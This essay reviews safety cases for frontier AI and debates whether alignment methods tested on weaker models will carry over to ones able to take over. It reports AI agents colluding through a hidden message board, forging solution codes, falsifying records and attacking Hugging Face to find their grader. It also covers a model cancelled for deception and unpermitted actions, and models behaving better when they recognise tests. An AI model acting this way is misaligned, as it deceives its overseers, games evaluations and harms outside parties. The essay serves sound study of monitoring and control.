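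Evidence about strict outside checks is somewhat better. The United States Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people on board, the Navy started the SUBSAFE programme. It requires documentary evidence that the parts that keep water out meet their specifications, and auditors check the work. The Navy has since lost only one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in other ways, so the programme does not account for the whole change, but its record is good enough to make its methods worth copying.

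A single reviewer can miss most of the major errors in a paper. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues deliberately inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to medical reviewers. On average, the reviewers found about three per paper, and a short training course made little difference.

Suppose an argument has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing it. By the formula for imperfect checks, a favourable review lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 1 in 150. Five favourable reviews would lower it to about 1 in 750 if each reviewer still had a one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw the others had missed. In practice, some flaws are hard for everyone to see, so the improvement would be smaller.

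Ord and colleagues suggest dividing experts into a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would criticise each other's work and revise it several times. Ord and colleagues think such methods, together with independent calculations and tests of predictions, could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems optimistic for review alone, since a thousandfold reduction would take about 17 independent reviewers, each with a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw. Reviewers with more time, access to the original data and a reward for finding faults might do much better, but someone would need to measure this, perhaps by hiding errors in the arguments they receive.

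### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. Context matters because a model that is safe in a closed test environment may be dangerous with access to the internet.

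On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for achieving good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow.

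The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main proposals. Developers would check that training tasks do not reward models for cheating, and restrict what models can reach from their test environments. They would monitor models during training, with a system that can automatically pause a run, and keep records that nobody can alter. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop training if that rate exceeded a set limit. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

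The limits on recognising tests address an important defeater. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, so a good result hardly supports the safety case. Measuring how often a model recognises tests is useful, but developers would also need to know how often it does so without revealing it.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* called the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines include asking staff for objections in advance and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto too. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would provide much more evidence, since safeguards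 might stop many attempts before one succeeded.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company uses several layers of protection so that one can limit the harm if another fails. After its AI agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped relying on isolated test environments alone to contain capable models. It now also monitors models and has its strongest ones try to escape. Several layers are better than one, but they could fail together, because a model capable enough to escape a test environment may also be better at hiding its intentions from a monitor.

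In one case, OpenAI cancelled a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a normal decision because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation therefore shows that a bad test result can stop a release, but not what OpenAI would do if a model were commercially attractive and the evidence of danger were less clear.

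In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects safety cases to fail under that pressure. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed for permission to continue, and might approve dangerous models. He also fears that without clear standards, auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The Nimrod case supports his worry that a formal process can give approval without finding the danger.

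But Westover's argument does not show that safety cases are useless. If nobody can make a convincing case for a model, a strict auditor should refuse to approve it. The danger he describes comes from treating an unconvincing case as good enough. Companies could reduce it by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would stop them, and by giving the decision to people who would not lose money or status by refusing.

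Long (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, usually placing whatever the designer controls inside it, and then specify the conditions in which people will use the system. Long argues that doing this for highly capable AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent agents work. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates why the boundary is hard to draw. A safety case for an AI agent in an isolated test environment might leave out other companies' computers, but those computers become relevant once the agent can reach them.

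In late November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal's first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A claim that monitoring is reliable is narrower than a claim that the model is safe, and developers can partly test it by instructing models to misbehave and counting how often the monitors notice. If the monitors caught all of 3,000 independent attempts, developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the monitors would miss fewer than one in a thousand attempts of the same kind. Developers would still need a separate argument that a model misbehaving without being instructed to would be as easy to catch.

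## The dispute over a single attempt at aligning superhuman AI

Safety cases for AI are useful only if evidence from present models applies to much more capable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that too little of it will, and that people will have only one attempt at aligning superhuman AI. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, gave 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, will be lethal. His argument about a single attempt, which he restated at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, has four premises:

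1. At some point, AI will be able to kill or disempower everyone if it tries.
2. Until then, people can test their alignment methods only on AI that cannot.
3. The change from one situation to the other will be large and will affect how AI behaves.
4. If the methods fail after the change, nobody will be able to correct them.

Almost by definition, safe tests involve only AI that cannot take over, because running an AI that could take over would already be the attempt. This limits what the tests can show, because an AI that reasons well will know when it cannot win and may behave well until it can. Yudkowsky compares developers to philosophers who choose a dictator for their city by watching how a boy behaves when he knows that they are watching and that adults can punish him.

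These premises imply that there will be only one attempt, but not that it will fail. To show that it will fail, Yudkowsky also needs to show that people won't learn enough beforehand. One of his reasons is the loss of Mars Observer, whose engineers knew the relevant physics and could test the parts on Earth. He thinks AI developers understand their models far less well and face a much larger change. The example shows that good knowledge may not be enough, but one failure is weak evidence of how often such knowledge falls short. Nine of the ten American landers that reached Mars worked.

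His other, better reason is that engineers succeed at projects they cannot repeat partly by choosing ones that should work according to established science. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, however carefully it was tested, because nobody has a good theory of what such a virus would be like. Engineers built the successful Mars landers on mechanisms they understood, but nobody has a comparable understanding of what determines a large neural network's behaviour.

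In the version of *AGI ruin* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky writes that he does not claim any of the difficulties he lists would defeat people who had 100 years and unlimited retries. He thinks the solutions might even be simple. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that a simpler function, the ReLU, worked better. He fears that people will have to align AGI with methods like the sigmoid, before anyone has found the simpler ones that work better.

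### Pure theory and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky denies ever having said that people must solve alignment by theory alone, though critics sometimes interpret him that way. MIRI published mathematical papers around 2015, but he says it never intended to get everything right by pure theory or to turn the mathematics directly into an AI. He also thinks mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, so he does not share the hopes of people who work on guaranteed safe AI. One reader understood his view to be that good theory would help a lot but not be enough, and that experiments without theory would help little.

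His main historical analogy is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders expected the forested Ardennes to delay an invading army for at least three days, and probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940, the German army came through the Ardennes faster than they had planned for, and France fell.

Yudkowsky uses the example to answer several objections. French soldiers fought many separate battles, but France could not repeat the war. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but it left no time to rebuild the defences. France also had experience of fighting Germany, which he thinks made things worse by giving its generals confidence in false beliefs.

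The analogy with the fall of France in 1940 is a good reply to the view that experience or gradual change guarantees a second chance. It is weaker evidence that people cannot learn enough beforehand. Yudkowsky mentions that French officials ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes, so France could have learned from a rehearsal. The German invasion was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. In one respect, the analogy understates the danger he has in mind, because other countries liberated France four years later, but nobody could do the same for humanity.

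### How much people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that people can't learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thought solving a scientific problem without such feedback would be incredibly hard, but he expected people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments.

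Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his question was always whether people can learn enough. One of them compares it to asking whether a household will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money. But another reader reread the 2022 list and concluded that Christiano's summary only mildly exaggerated how negative it was about evidence from weaker AI.

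A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* concluded that the two sides really disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will still apply to AI that could take over. The commenter did not think Yudkowsky's arguments could determine the amount. Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the same discussion, thinks each new level of capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which work with weaker AI can substantially reduce. How much that work helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker models resemble the stronger ones.

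The answer depends heavily on this quantity. Suppose ten things change between the last safe tests and the attempt, such as the AI's design, its training and its opportunities to act unobserved. If each change independently has a 5 per cent chance of defeating the alignment methods, the methods have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If each has a 30 per cent chance, that falls to about 3 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances. Even at 5 per cent per change, the attempt would carry a 40 per cent risk of failure, which would be acceptable only if failure would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as success would do good. Someone can therefore reject Yudkowsky's pessimism about learning and still agree that nobody should go ahead yet.

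There may also be more than one critical try, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. Another commenter estimated that a single try by people with ordinary optimism would have about a two-thirds chance of success. Two independent tries would both succeed only 44 per cent of the time. If the doubt is about whether one method works at all, and people use that method both times, the chance of both succeeding stays at two-thirds. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, the commenter put the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent.

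### Whether any AI will be able to take over

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith questions the premise that AI will be able to disempower everyone. He calls this ability a *decisive strategic advantage* and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
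| Coordination | Several AIs try together | Rely less on AIs to restrain one another, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time, without a shared plan | Very difficult, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a longer period, without a shared plan | Notice and correct each case before the next |

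Carlsmith thinks that people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, and that they might succeed. But they may need other superhuman AIs to do it, for example to stop a superhuman hacker or to supervise an assistant whose work no human understands. Together, those AIs could then overpower humanity. They might not need to communicate, because a war, or seeing one AI rebel, could give many of them a reason to seek power at once. If AI development continues, Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to overpower humanity.

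Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have AIs restrain one another could also fail, and people could not try again if it did. He expects superhuman AIs to bargain with one another and divide the gains, leaving nothing for humans. He is right that a balance of power would be an untested safeguard, but it could still reduce the risk, depending on how independent the AIs are. Suppose a takeover requires three AIs, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having aims that favour one. If their aims are independent, the chance that all three favour a takeover is 0.1 per cent. If one flaw in their training would affect them all, the chance stays close to 10 per cent. Developers use similar training methods, so the risk could easily be nearer 10 per cent than 0.1 per cent.

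### Preparing for failure or making trial and error possible

John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if people can align AI by trial and error, they will probably survive anyway. Most of the danger is therefore in cases where trial and error fails, and he wants researchers to concentrate on those. It might fail because AI suddenly becomes much more capable, because AI deceives its developers, or because people can't measure what they want. A campaigner can try different messages to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error is a poor way to learn how to help Bob decide whether to vote for her.

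Beren Millidge objects that people's choices affect whether trial and error will work. He thinks solving a major scientific problem without feedback is nearly hopeless, and would rather put more effort into making feedback possible, for instance by building secure test environments and tools for detecting deception.

A simple calculation supports his objection. Suppose trial and error has a 60 per cent chance of working, and people have a 95 per cent chance of surviving if it works and a 5 per cent chance if it fails. The total risk is 41 per cent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from cases where trial and error fails, as Wentworth says. Research that doubled the chance of survival in those cases would reduce the total risk by 2 percentage points. Research that raised the chance of trial and error working from 60 to 65 per cent would reduce it by 4.5 points. To decide what to work on,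 researchers therefore need to know which of these improvements is easier to make, as well as where the danger lies.

Millidge also suggests ways to keep trial and error from hiding faults. If developers try 20 unsafe versions of a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Statisticians correct for this by making the test stricter as the number of tries grows, in this case by allowing each version only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck. Developers could also keep some tests out of training and abandon the project if a model fails one. This would catch a model that had learned to pass only the usual tests, but not one that could recognise any test.

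adamShimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, makes a more basic objection. The Apollo programme reached the Moon by testing everything until it stopped breaking. To do the same with very powerful AI, people would first need a guarantee that the tests were safe, and he thinks that finding one is almost as hard as solving alignment. That may be true of AI that could already take over, but weaker models leave much more room for useful mistakes.

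*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, written in 2025 in reply to Wentworth, asks whether people know that trial and error will fail. It imagines Yunna, an AI comparable to a thousand fast and very clever people, whose developers can read her reasoning and have trained her to accept correction and shutdown. The essay gives a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project, 50 per cent that deception would, and 70 per cent that confusion about the goal would. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. The author presents the essay as thinking aloud and considers the project reckless but not certain to fail.

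A commenter on the essay objected that training rewards Yunna for answers that look honest rather than for being honest, and that she might find it easier to fake examining her own mind than to do it. The author compared this objection to doubting that a student who passes many varied algebra tests understands algebra. But an AI with unwanted aims would have a reason to hide them, whereas a student gains little by hiding an ability.

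Others propose increasing capability in smaller steps. Before training a slightly more capable model, developers would have to show that the current one is aligned and explain why. They would test their theories by predicting how each new model will behave, and build defences to limit the damage from mistakes. This would take time, so companies would have to compete much less fiercely than they do now.

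Small steps would keep each new model similar in ability to the last, but at some point an AI that would lose if it rebelled will have a successor, perhaps only slightly more capable, that would win. Small steps help more if AIs misjudge their chances. If ten successive models all had hostile aims, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of rebelling too early, people would have about an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one failed rebellion. They would then have to correct the aims, because merely training the next model not to rebel might teach it to wait.

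### Hume and aviation safety

Some people who doubt predictions of disaster cite David Hume's argument that we learn about causes only from experience. Nobody has experience of superhuman AI, so they think nobody can be very sure, from a long chain of reasoning alone, that it will kill everyone. This is a fair criticism of near-certainty, but it applies equally to near-certainty that superhuman AI will be safe. Hume also argued that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, and anyone who expects superhuman AI to behave like present models is relying on that resemblance.

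In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker proposed aviation safety as a model for AI safety. Engineers find particular faults, such as metal fatigue in an engine, and require inspections that prevent them, without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They also test aircraft, add backups and watch for warning signs, so they do not always need a crash to learn from. Decker expects developers to make AI safe in the same way, and to use AI models to monitor one another. He was criticising *AI 2040*, a plan to pause development once AI is highly capable and use it to study alignment. He thinks people cannot align a technology before it exists, just as they cannot prevent crashes of flying saucers nobody has built. One reader replied that the plan's researchers would be working with real, very capable AI models.

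Scott Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him, all much stronger than they are. They are not worried, because beatings have always worked. Alexander asks whether this method would work on Decker, and if not, why it should work on AI.

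The story assumes that the slave wants to be free, so it is no evidence that AI will want anything similar. But it does show a possibility that the aviation model leaves out, which is that a system might adapt to inspection and repair. Inspecting a cracked engine part does not change how it performs, and fixing one crack does not make others harder to find. adamShimi gives cancer as a closer comparison, because a tumour can adapt when doctors block only some of the signals that help it grow. Aviation also had the advantage that society could survive the loss of an aircraft and change the next one.

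Another reader of Decker's essay thought the disagreement begins with present models. Decker believes these models are already aligned and expects more capable ones to be much the same. People who think present models are not aligned can make the same extrapolation and reach the opposite conclusion.

### What recent models have shown

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train two OpenAI models not to break rules secretly or withhold information. In tests, the rate of covert behaviour in one of them, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made covert behaviour less common. If a model recognised four out of five tests and always behaved well in those, a rate of 0.4 per cent across all the tests would mean a rate of 2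 per cent in real use.

Later that month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Yudkowsky's supporters can argue that the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use has already appeared in fairly weak models and will probably grow as models become more capable. Christiano's supporters can argue that researchers discovered the gap early, measured part of it and found a way to reduce it. Both are right about these models, but neither side can say how long researchers will be able to keep finding and reducing such gaps.

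The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more worrying. Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on 898 hacking problems, and each agent was meant to work alone. In June, some agents found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and blocked it without working out what was happening. In July, the agents found a better way, and about 1,200 of them shared a message board.

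Some of the problems were impossible to solve, so the agents worked together to cheat. They learned to forge the codes that counted as solutions, and METR found 96 agents with falsified records of what they had done. Several hundred then joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for the program that scored their answers.

For Yudkowsky's side, the main lesson is that alignment training, including training in honesty, did not prevent any of this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts OpenAI brought in to investigate, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months AI agents would be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

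The other side can point out that people survived the failure and could study it in detail. The agents made little effort to hide from humans and did not wait until they were powerful enough to succeed. Alexander also cites research suggesting that bad habits learned from this kind of training do not immediately spread to very different situations. Developers can also remove impossible problems from their tests.

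The June incident is the best evidence here about trial and error. OpenAI removed a symptom, but the underlying behaviour returned a few weeks later in a more serious form. Wentworth expects trial and error to fail in this way. However, a proper investigation in June might have prevented the July attack, so the failure shows how badly people can use feedback, but not that feedback was unavailable.

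Each side can also point to GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the model's release after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Christiano's side can say that the tests revealed this fault while people could still respond, while Yudkowsky's side can say that training had left it in a model that OpenAI planned to release in October. The tests may have missed other faults, and cancelling a public release does not remove the risk from using a model inside the company.

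### What would settle how much carries over

Both sides expected weaker models to misbehave, so another incident would be little evidence for either. Testing whether the remedies for one generation of models work on the next would be more useful. Developers could settle on an alignment method, publish a prediction of how often the next model will deceive people or exceed its permissions, and then compare the prediction with the results in tests and real use. If such predictions held for ten generations, the rule for failure-free records would still give a 1 in 12 chance of failure in the next one, assuming that the next change was like the others.

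Researchers could learn faster by testing across larger gaps. They could develop a method using only models from three years ago and apply it to present ones, then repeat the experiment with models from two years ago and one year ago. It would be good evidence for Christiano's view if the method worked almost as well across three years as across one, and for Yudkowsky's if it worked much less well. But if models later improved much faster, they might make three years' worth of past progress in only a few months.

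Another experiment would test whether people can find an aim that an AI is hiding. One team would train a model to behave well until a particular opportunity arose, and a second team would try to discover the hidden aim. If the second team succeeded in 45 of 50 cases, the rule for records that include failures would give it an 88 per cent chance of succeeding in the next similar case. An aim that arose by accident might be harder to find than one that researchers had planted.

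None of these experiments includes an AI that could take over. The closest safe substitute is to convince a weaker model that it could and see what it does. This works only if the model believes the deception, and more capable models will probably be harder to fool. If a model believed the deception in only one in ten trials, 3,000 trials without a rebellion would support a claim of at most one rebellion in 100 real opportunities, rather than the one in 1,000 they would support if it had believed every time. Researchers would also need a way to tell how often the model had believed them.
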